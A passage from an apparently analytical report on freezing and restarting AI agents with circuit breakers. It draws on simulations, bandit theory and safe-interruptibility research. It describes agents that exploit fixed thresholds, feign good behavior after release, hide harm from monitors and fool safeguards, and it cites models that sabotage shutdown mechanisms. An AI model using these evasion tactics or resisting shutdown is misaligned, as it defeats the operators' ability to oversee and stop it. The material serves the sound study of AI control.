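| Deceptive agents | 1 | 1 |
| Adversaries | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from a beneficial interaction | 2.0 | 2.5 |
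| Loss from a harmful interaction | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Harm to others from a harmful interaction | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Transaction tax | None | 10% |
| Freeze threshold | None | 0.35 |
| Chance of an audit | None | 25% |
| Reputation kept from one epoch to the next | 100% | 85% |
| Toxicity | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Welfare | 181.4 | 108.5 |

The strict scenario has an additional opportunist and an adversary. If toxicity stayed the same with a worse group of agents, the controls may have helped. The payoffs also differ, so the 40 percent gap in welfare doesn't measure how much governance reduced welfare.

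Aiersilan and Savitt's tests of individual controls allow a fairer comparison, because they change one control at a time and apparently keep the agents and payoffs of the strict scenario:

| Controls in the strict scenario | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| Freeze threshold raised to 0.80 | 0.327 | 147.0 |
| No transaction tax | 0.294 | 136.2 |
| No audits | 0.299 | 111.9 |
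| No reputation decay | 0.292 | 117.7 |

The freeze was the only control that made interactions safer, though it had considerable drawbacks. The tax reduced welfare by 20 percent and, if anything, slightly raised toxicity. The claim that strict governance doesn't improve safety therefore groups the freeze with controls that didn't work.

This also counts against the mildest step in Tomašev and colleagues' design, which raises transaction costs. But SWARM taxes honest and harmful agents alike, whereas their design can raise costs for particular agents. Most of SWARM's agents follow fixed rules and can't respond to a tax by behaving better. In a companion test with agents that could learn, charging for harm worked much better.

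### Staying just under the threshold

An agent that knows the threshold can do harm without triggering a freeze. Suppose the breaker freezes an agent when the average toxicity of its recent interactions reaches 0.35. If the agent's good interactions have a toxicity of 0.20 and its bad ones 0.80, the average reaches the threshold when a quarter of the interactions are bad. An agent that keeps the share slightly lower can continue indefinitely.

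Aiersilan and Savitt tested a group with three such agents, which they call threshold dancers. The group had the highest welfare of all seven scenarios, 354.8, but its toxicity was 0.353, and no run met the safety criteria. They conclude that agents can exploit fixed thresholds.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the freeze threshold is given as about 0.35 in the discussion but 0.80 in the list of settings. If 0.80 is correct, the group's average toxicity was far below the threshold, and the scenario mainly shows what happens when a breaker's threshold is too high to make a difference.

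In a more convincing companion case, a simulated agent cut its costs by 98 percent over 579 interactions while the quality of its work declined, but it passed every pass-or-fail test. Measures of the trend and spread in quality detected the decline, so a trigger can catch some of these agents if it responds to gradual worsening as well as to a fixed threshold.

Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring from agents, and Reid and colleagues also want some trigger conditions kept secret. Stock exchanges, by contrast, publish their thresholds. Secrecy makes a threshold harder to exploit, but it also keeps honest operators from checking whether their agents are close to a freeze. The secrecy may not last, because an operator with ten agents could run each at a slightly different level of toxicity and see which ones the breaker freezes.

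SWARM also includes adversaries that respond to being frozen. After the freeze ends, they behave well briefly to improve their scores, then resume doing harm. If full release depends on good behavior after the freeze, the observation period would therefore need to last longer than these agents would keep behaving well.

A "red team" scenario combined four honest agents with four adversaries, two of them of this type. After an early period of exploitation, all activity stopped, with no interactions in later epochs. According to Aiersilan and Savitt, the safety mechanisms eventually shut the system down. This also left the honest agents with nobody to work with.

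Toxicity in this scenario was 0.308, hardly worse than the baseline, because it counts only interactions that took place. An operator who looked only at toxicity would miss the collapse. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, avoid this mistake by requiring any control to keep the risk of a specified harm below a ceiling and useful service above a floor. A total shutdown meets the risk requirement but still fails overall because it provides no useful service.

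### What a freeze doesn't reach

Freezing the right agent may not stop its work. Han and Boyle imagine a delivery service run by agents. Planners supply routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents fix broken communication links. At first every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes.

Checkers then learn to save verified routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore failed links. The next time the supervisor closes a region, a checker sends a saved route over a repaired link, and vehicles keep entering. Freezing the planners would not help, because the other agents no longer need them. The supervisor had no warning that the control had stopped working, because every agent had stayed within its role and deliveries had been getting faster.

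Han and Boyle would put the control at the last step before the harm. The interface that sends out vehicles would accept an order only with a current authorization for that region, no matter how old the route is. This works only while every order passes through the interface, so the supervisor has to check that again before any update that adds a link or lets dispatchers delegate their authority.

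Something similar to the hypothetical delivery service case happened in 2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share chats and files. Reid and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list. Freezing o3 after the first hour would have left the file in place. The same problem occurred in Barbi and colleagues' detective game when they reset one agent but left its false claims in the conversation.

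Delegation causes another gap. When an operator stops an agent, any agents it started may keep running with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass automatically from each agent to all those it started. As a backup, they suggest time limits after which agents stop by themselves, and caps on how many can run at once. Tomašev and colleagues would also track every task an agent has delegated.

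An agent can keep acting on permissions after they have been withdrawn. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company mistakenly authorizes a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A freeze that works by revoking permissions has the same flaw unless software checks them before every important action.

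Freezing an agent is harder when agents belong to many organizations, because no administrator controls every copy. A frozen agent's owner may also be able to register it again under a new name. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people.

Without a central registry, no one can reliably tell everyone that an agent's credentials are no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage but are awkward for agents that run for months. Even a single company can lose track of its own agents. When OpenAI shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack, it missed a version.

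Some models also resist being stopped. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites more than 100,000 trials in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, with some doing so in up to 97 percent of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown did not reliably prevent this. The behavior was much rarer in realistic scenarios without pressure, at about 16 percent.

However, a model only produces text, and an ordinary program turns that text into an email, a payment or a command. Perez points out that an operator can revoke that program's passwords or cut its connections no matter what the model writes. This is another reason to keep the freeze mechanism outside the model.

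An agent can also fail by stopping too readily. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. The system needs to verify who sent a freeze command, or an attacker can use it to disable an agent.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping most agents means losing little more than the work they would have done, but some systems are dangerous to stop suddenly. A chemical plant holds hot material under pressure, and cutting the power can cause the release the stop was meant to prevent, so operators shut it down in a fixed order. Modern trains often don't brake automatically when a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, because the driver may need to reach a platform where people can get out safely.

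A frozen agent can likewise leave work half finished. Perez notes that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to deal with each of them. If an agent is frozen after selling a client's old investments but before buying the new ones, the client is left holding cash.

A runaway freight train in Quebec in 2013 shows how shutting something down can remove a protection that people didn't know they depended on. The engineer had parked the train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic and set too few hand brakes, so air brakes were helping to hold it. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. No other locomotive was running to maintain the air pressure, so it leaked away, and the hand brakes could not hold the train.

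The most serious case is an agent that runs an essential service. Perez imagines one that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of the country's drinking water. Freezing the agent stops the diversion, but the plants take days to recover, and people have no other source of water in the meantime. Tomašev and colleagues exempt essential activity from a system-wide pause, but the operator has to decide in advance which activity is essential. In this example, the exemption would also protect the faulty agent.

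A stop can affect more users than intended if the operator can't target it precisely. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its AI models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access worldwide by July 1, after training a filter to block the security bypass that had prompted the order.

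A stop can also cause harm that continues after it ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, new permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

The law gives operators little guidance on stopping and restarting AI systems. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and other AI governance documents and found that only seven contain binding requirements to be able to stop a system. None fully sets out what an operator must preserve during a stop or when the system may restart. Failing to stop a system is more common than stopping one wrongly. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, and in about 80 percent of them the system was not stopped.

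Han and Boyle argue that stopping an agent needs less evidence than restarting it. They would let an operator impose a narrow emergency restriction immediately, but require new evidence and independent approval to lift it. That is a sensible default for agents whose work can wait, but stopping an agent that provides an essential service may also need strong evidence.

Freezing an agent is worthwhile only if the probability of a fault is greater than *C*/*D*, where *C* is the cost of freezing it and *D* is the damage that freezing would prevent if the agent is faulty. For an agent that writes advertisements, *C* might be $100 and *D* $10,000, so any probability above 1 percent is enough. For one that runs a water supply, *C* might be $5 million and *D* $10 million, so the probability must be above 50 percent. If a manual backup can take over and reduce *C* to $500,000, the threshold falls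 to 5 percent, and the operator can reasonably freeze the agent much earlier.

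## What is lost when a frozen agent would have learned

The loss from freezing an agent is hard to estimate while the agent is still learning, because it includes the work the agent would have done after it improved. A circuit breaker trips based on the agent's record so far. Early mistakes are a normal part of learning, so a fixed threshold is most likely to stop an agent early on, when it has the most left to learn.

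Suppose a company's new refund agent keeps notes on its errors and rereads them before each case. It gets 30 percent of cases wrong in its first week and would get 5 percent wrong by its fourth. A breaker with a 20 percent error threshold freezes it after the first week, and the company never releases it. The company loses the agent's later work, but its records contain only the 30 percent error rate and the freeze, so it has no evidence that the freeze was a mistake. Leaving a bad agent running is a much easier mistake to notice, because the agent keeps producing errors.

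### The hot stove effect

Organization researchers call this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*. The name comes from a story, retold in Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, about a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that any process that repeats whatever has worked is biased against options that look worse at first than they are, especially risky and new ones.

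Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even if a bad start only reduces the number of further trials, rather than ending them. In the main example, an option's results vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is above zero, and once more otherwise. The learner then averages all the results. The mean of these final averages across learners is −0.141, and about 59 percent of learners end up with a negative average.

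If the first two trials average +1, ten more trials bring the overall average down to about 0.17. If they average −1, a single further trial raises it only to about −0.67. The overall average therefore keeps most of the effect of early bad luck but little of the effect of early good luck.

Denrell's formula also gives the error for other numbers of trials after a bad start, with ten after a good one:

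| Further trials after a bad start | Average error in the final estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.034 |
| 1 | −0.141 |
| None | −0.235 |

Five trials remove most of the error that a permanent freeze would leave, which is a reason to keep testing a frozen agent in a limited way.

Better statistics help only partly. Learners who update by Bayes' rule are right on average, but Denrell showed that most of them still end up with estimates that are too low when the results follow normal distributions. A minority with much higher estimates brings the average up to the correct value.

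Careful planning doesn't remove the bias either. Denrell and Le Mens (2020), in *Revisiting the Competency Trap*, considered a rational learner who looks ahead and explores the optimal amount. This learner still comes to prefer options that start well and get worse, even when options that start badly and improve are equally valuable.

The effect has some empirical support. The research summary *Hot Stove Effect* cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin in which managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less than other managers.

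Denrell and March also found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias by giving doubtful options more of a chance, but it also means persisting longer with options that never become good. A breaker with a looser threshold has the same drawback, because it spares agents that will always be bad along with those that would have improved.

### When it is safe to drop a slow starter

Mathematicians study this choice as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, in which someone divides a fixed number of tries among several options of unknown value. In an *improving bandit*, an option's reward grows with use.

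*Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (Heidari, Kearns and Roth, 2016) uses the example of workers who get better at an unfamiliar task, such as tracing neurons in brain images. It assumes that a worker's output per task lies between 0 and 1 and never falls, and that each improvement is no larger than the one before. The best plan in hindsight is then to give every task to one worker, so the manager has to find out which one.

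Under these assumptions, each worker's output at worst stays at its present level and at best keeps rising by the size of its latest improvement until it reaches 1. The manager drops a worker only if that worker's best case is worse than somebody else's worst case, so the best worker always stays.

Here is an example with three agents, a horizon of 100 tasks and ten tasks completed by each:

| | Steady agent | Slow starter, still improving | Slow starter, leveling off |
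|---|---|---|---|
| Total output so far | 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Output on the latest task | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Latest improvement | 0 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Worst-case total after 100 tasks | 49.0 | 19.1 | 19.5 |
| Best-case total after 100 tasks | 49.0 | 75.5 | 31.8 |

The manager can drop the agent that is leveling off, since even its best case is below 49, but has to keep the one that is still improving, although their latest outputs are the same. A breaker that measures only current performance would treat the two alike.

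A manager can rely on current performance to choose between workers if they get worse with practice, for example because they are bored. Heidari and colleagues proved that always picking the worker with the best latest result then loses at most one unit of output per worker. If workers improve with practice, a manager who follows the same rule can fail to give a second task to the worker who would have become the best.

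But the safe rule can be slow. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran, 2024) gives an example with two options that improve at the same rate until halfway through the available time, when one stops improving. By then it is too late to gain anything by switching to the other.

More options make the problem harder. *Mitigating Disparity while Maximizing Reward* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022) proves that with *k* options, any rule that doesn't use chance can end up with as little as 2/*k* of the best possible total. With ten options, that is 20 percent, while giving every option equal turns can earn as little as 2 percent. The paper's method stays with an option until that option stops improving, and its guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible for rules that don't use chance.

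Choosing at random improves the guarantee. Blum and Ravichandran's method picks an option at random and keeps it as long as its latest reward is at least *m* × *t*/*T*, where *t* is the number of tries so far, *T* is the total number available and *m* is the best option's final reward. If the best agent would earn $100 on the last of 100 days, an agent has to earn at least $10 on its tenth day and $40 on its fortieth. The best agent always passes because its rewards grow by less and less, which keeps them above a straight line to the final reward. A circuit breaker could similarly start new agents with a low performance threshold and raise it as they gain experience.

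If good agents usually learn quickly, the requirement can rise sooner. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) replaces *t*/*T* with (*t*/*T*)^*α*, where *α* is between 0 and 1. With *α* = 0.5, the agent would have to earn about $32 on day 10 and $63 on day 40.

They propose choosing *α* from the complete learning curves of earlier cases. A company that removed all its slow starters has no complete curves for them, so good agents would always appear to start well in its data. The choice of *α* may not matter much in practice. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (Ravichandran, 2026) reports tests in which the options were 22 machine-learning methods. On most of the 27 datasets, changing *α* made little difference compared with the uncertainty in the results.

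All these guarantees hold only if improvements shrink over time. As Blum and Ravichandran point out, an agent that fails for weeks and then suddenly succeeds looks exactly like one that will always fail until it succeeds. The operator can't safely drop such an agent on its record alone and has to estimate its chance of success.

### Keep, remove or try

Suppose an agent costs *c* per period while it is learning. With probability *q* it succeeds after *L* periods and then earns *b* per period until period *T*, when the company would replace it anyway. If it fails, it keeps costing *c* per period. Removing it now costs and earns nothing.

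If the company keeps the agent whatever happens, the expected gain is

*q*[*b*(*T* − *L*) − *cL*] − (1 − *q*)*cT*.

This is positive if *q* is greater than *cT*/((*b* + *c*)(*T* − *L*)). If the company instead tries the agent for *L* periods and removes it if it has failed, the expected gain is

*qb*(*T* − *L*) − *cL*,

which is positive if *q* is greater than *cL*/(*b*(*T* − *L*)).

With *c* = 1, *b* = 2, *T* = 100 and *L* = 20, keeping the agent for good breaks even at a 42 percent chance of success, while a trial breaks even at 12.5 percent. On average, an agent with a 30 percent chance would lose the company 28 if kept for good but earn it 28 if given a trial.

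Rare disasters can reverse this. Suppose each period of the trial also carries a 1 percent chance of a loss of 1,000. This raises *c*, the average cost per period, from 1 to 11 during the trial. The trial then costs 220 on average, while even an agent certain to succeed would earn only 160 afterward, so a trial is never worthwhile. But because 82 percent of trials would pass without such a loss, a company that had run only a few could easily conclude that they were cheap.

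A hard limit of 100 on each loss lowers the average cost to 2 per period, which makes the trial worthwhile again if the chance of success is above 25 percent. Both calculations assume that a successful agent stops causing such losses. If the 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 continued, even a successful agent would lose 8 per period on average.

If the company could immediately replace the agent with one that earns 1 per period, the trial would also cost the replacement's earnings, and the required chance would rise from 12.5 to 50 percent. Immediate replacement is often realistic for software, because an operator can copy an agent that already works.

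Waiting for an agent to learn is also harder to justify when the company will soon replace it. If the company plans to do so after 30 periods, a 20-period trial leaves ten periods to recover the losses. Even if the agent were certain to succeed, the company would only break even. Companies replace AI models often, so this may be true of many agents.

A longer trial isn't always better either. In Ravichandran's model of persistence, a person gives up a steady income for a project that pays only after an unknown amount of effort. If the project requires more effort than even the most persistent person will put in, persistence reduces total income because it delays the return to steady work.

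*q* is the hardest number to estimate because frozen agents produce no evidence about it. An operator can estimate it by leaving some randomly chosen flagged agents running under hard limits. If 15 out of 50 eventually succeed, the estimate is 30 percent, give or take about 13 percentage points. The low end of that range, 17 percent, is above the 12.5 percent that the basic trial requires but below the 25 percent needed if each trial period carries a 1 percent chance of losing 100.

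### What a freeze teaches an agent

If developers train an agent on its own experience, freezes affect what it learns. Suppose an agent can do a sorting job worth 6 points or a delivery worth 10. Deliveries take two steps, and operators stop half of them after the first, so the agent gets no points for those. A delivery then earns 5 points on average, so the agent may learn to always choose sorting. It may also learn to prevent the stops, for example by disabling the stop button. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, describes this danger.

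*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines agents that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. The paper treats an interruption as an action forced on the agent, so the effect on learning depends on how the training method calculates the value of each step.

Q-learning values each step as if the agent will take the best available action next. After the first step of a delivery, the best action is to finish it, so Q-learning values the delivery at 10 points however often the operators step in. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually follows, including a forced stop, so it values the delivery at 5 points. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

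The result holds only if the operators let the agent finish some deliveries, since otherwise it will never observe the 10 points. The training data must also record each stop as a forced action. If the software records a stop as a completed delivery that earned nothing, Q-learning will undervalue deliveries as well.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) extended the theory of safe interruptibility to groups in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In a group, an agent can also learn from interruptions of others. They thought news reports were misleading when they called the idea a "big red button" for dangerous AI, because building the button is easy compared with training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

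Say agent A passes parts to agent B, and operators sometimes freeze B. If A can see B's actions, it can learn separate values for handing over a part when B is working and when B is frozen. El Mhamdi and colleagues found realistic conditions under which this learning is safe. Those conditions are not enough if A sees only its own actions, because its handovers sometimes fail for reasons it can't see, and it may learn to avoid B. The remedy is to detect interruptions and leave observations affected by them out of the training data.

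Later experiments showed that agents can also learn to get around a safeguard. In a 2018 study by Saunders and colleagues, an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the software meant to block its dangerous actions.

The guarantee for Q-learning doesn't automatically carry over to language models. Developers often train them on the scores of whole runs, without a separate value for each action. If an interrupted run scores zero, training makes everything that led to the interruption less likely. The agent may learn to cause less harm, but it can also avoid the zero by hiding the harm from the monitor. Leaving interrupted runs out of training removes this reward for hiding harm, but the agent then doesn't learn from those runs to avoid causing it. A developer could instead review runs and score the harm itself, whether or not the breaker fired.

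### Evidence from agents that could learn

The agents that the breaker froze in the main SWARM study followed fixed rules and so could not have improved. The welfare losses in section 7 therefore include no lost learning. For agents that can learn, a tight threshold could cause larger losses.

In the same study, welfare fell from 262 to −67 when each agent was charged the full amount for harm, and toxicity didn't change. In a companion simulation, Aiersilan and Savitt combined the charge with an adaptive threshold for accepting interactions, and toxicity was 34 percent lower and welfare 137 percent higher than with fixed thresholds. They also report that welfare recovered substantially when agents could learn from rejection and improve their work, but they don't report how much of the gain came from learning.

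The companion test did not freeze any agents. A rejected agent gets immediate feedback and can soon try again, while a frozen agent gets no feedback until the freeze ends. The result is a good argument for prompt feedback, but it doesn't measure how much learning a freeze prevents. Measuring that would require running the same learning agents with freezes of different lengths.

### Ways to bring an agent back

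An operator who has frozen an agent can choose between several forms of release:

| Method | What the agent can still learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short freeze | Nothing during the freeze, then as before | The fault may return |
| Probation under hard limits | Lessons from real work | Some real harm, and good behavior may end with the probation |
| Sandboxed practice | Lessons from simulated work | Real work may be different |
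| Reset to an earlier version | Everything again from that version onward | Useful recent lessons disappear, and the fault may develop again |

A single short freeze does little damage to learning. In the example with a 30 percent chance of success, a freeze of five periods during the trial delays any success by five periods, which lowers the trial's expected value by 3. But ten such freezes leave 30 periods of useful work instead of 80, and the expected value falls from 28 to −2. A breaker that fires at every early mistake can therefore make a trial pointless even if each freeze is brief.

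Probation lets the agent do real work with smaller amounts of money, fewer permissions or a person's approval for each important action. It also gives the operator the extra trials that reduce the hot stove effect. The limits can loosen as the agent's record improves, while the required standard rises, as in Blum and Ravichandran's rule. But a lenient start gives the owner of a frozen agent a reason to re-register it under a new name, so the first limits should be low enough that a new agent can't do much harm.

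Probation is less reliable against agents that behave well only until their release, like the adversaries in SWARM. Random checks after probation help more than a longer fixed period, because the agent can't tell when it could misbehave again without being caught.

A *sandbox* is a test environment closed off from real systems. If agents learn as well there as from real work, and at the same cost, the sandbox removes the risk of the 1,000 loss and the required chance of success falls back to 12.5 percent. If only half the agents that would learn from real work also learn in the sandbox, the required chance doubles to 25 percent. The sandbox also has to stay closed, and OpenAI's test environment did not stay closed in July 2026.

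The operator can also let a frozen agent receive real cases and propose actions that nobody carries out. In the refund example, staff could decide the cases and compare the agent's proposals with their own decisions. This provides the evidence that a freeze normally prevents the operator from collecting, at almost no risk. It works less well for trading, where the agent's own orders would have changed the prices it sees next.

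A reset restores the agent's model, notes or both from a saved copy. If an agent learned well for 15 periods and then picked up a bad habit, going back to period 15 loses much less learning than starting again. But the operator has to know when the habit began, and if it is detected late, the recent copies may already have it. If the same experience would produce the habit again, the operator also has to change the task or the training. When several agents share files, the reset has to cover those files too.

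### When the developer does the learning

Many deployed agents don't learn from their mistakes, though much of the objection to freezing assumes they do. Training sets a language model's weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Unless other software saves notes for the agent or feeds its runs back into training, the agent can make the same error in its thousandth case as in its first. Leaving such an agent running allows more harm without improving it.

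Developers improve the agent instead, by rewriting its instructions, adding a filter or retraining the model. They need a record of its errors, but they can work from that record while the agent is frozen. Anthropic, for example, trained its new filter while the two models it had withdrawn in June 2026 were offline.

In the keep-or-remove rule, *L* then becomes the time a repair takes, *c* its cost per period and *q* the chance that it works. The agent can't cause the 1,000 loss while it is frozen, so a repair that costs 1 per period is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 12.5 percent. A repair is often worth more than this calculation suggests, because it can improve every copy of the agent, while an agent's own notes may help only that agent.

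This reply is strong for faults that developers can reproduce from the logs, but weaker for agents that keep useful notes, systems that train continuously, and rare faults that developers can't understand without more examples. The hot stove effect can also appear in the company's own decisions, since a company that bans an agent after a bad first month may never try the repaired version.
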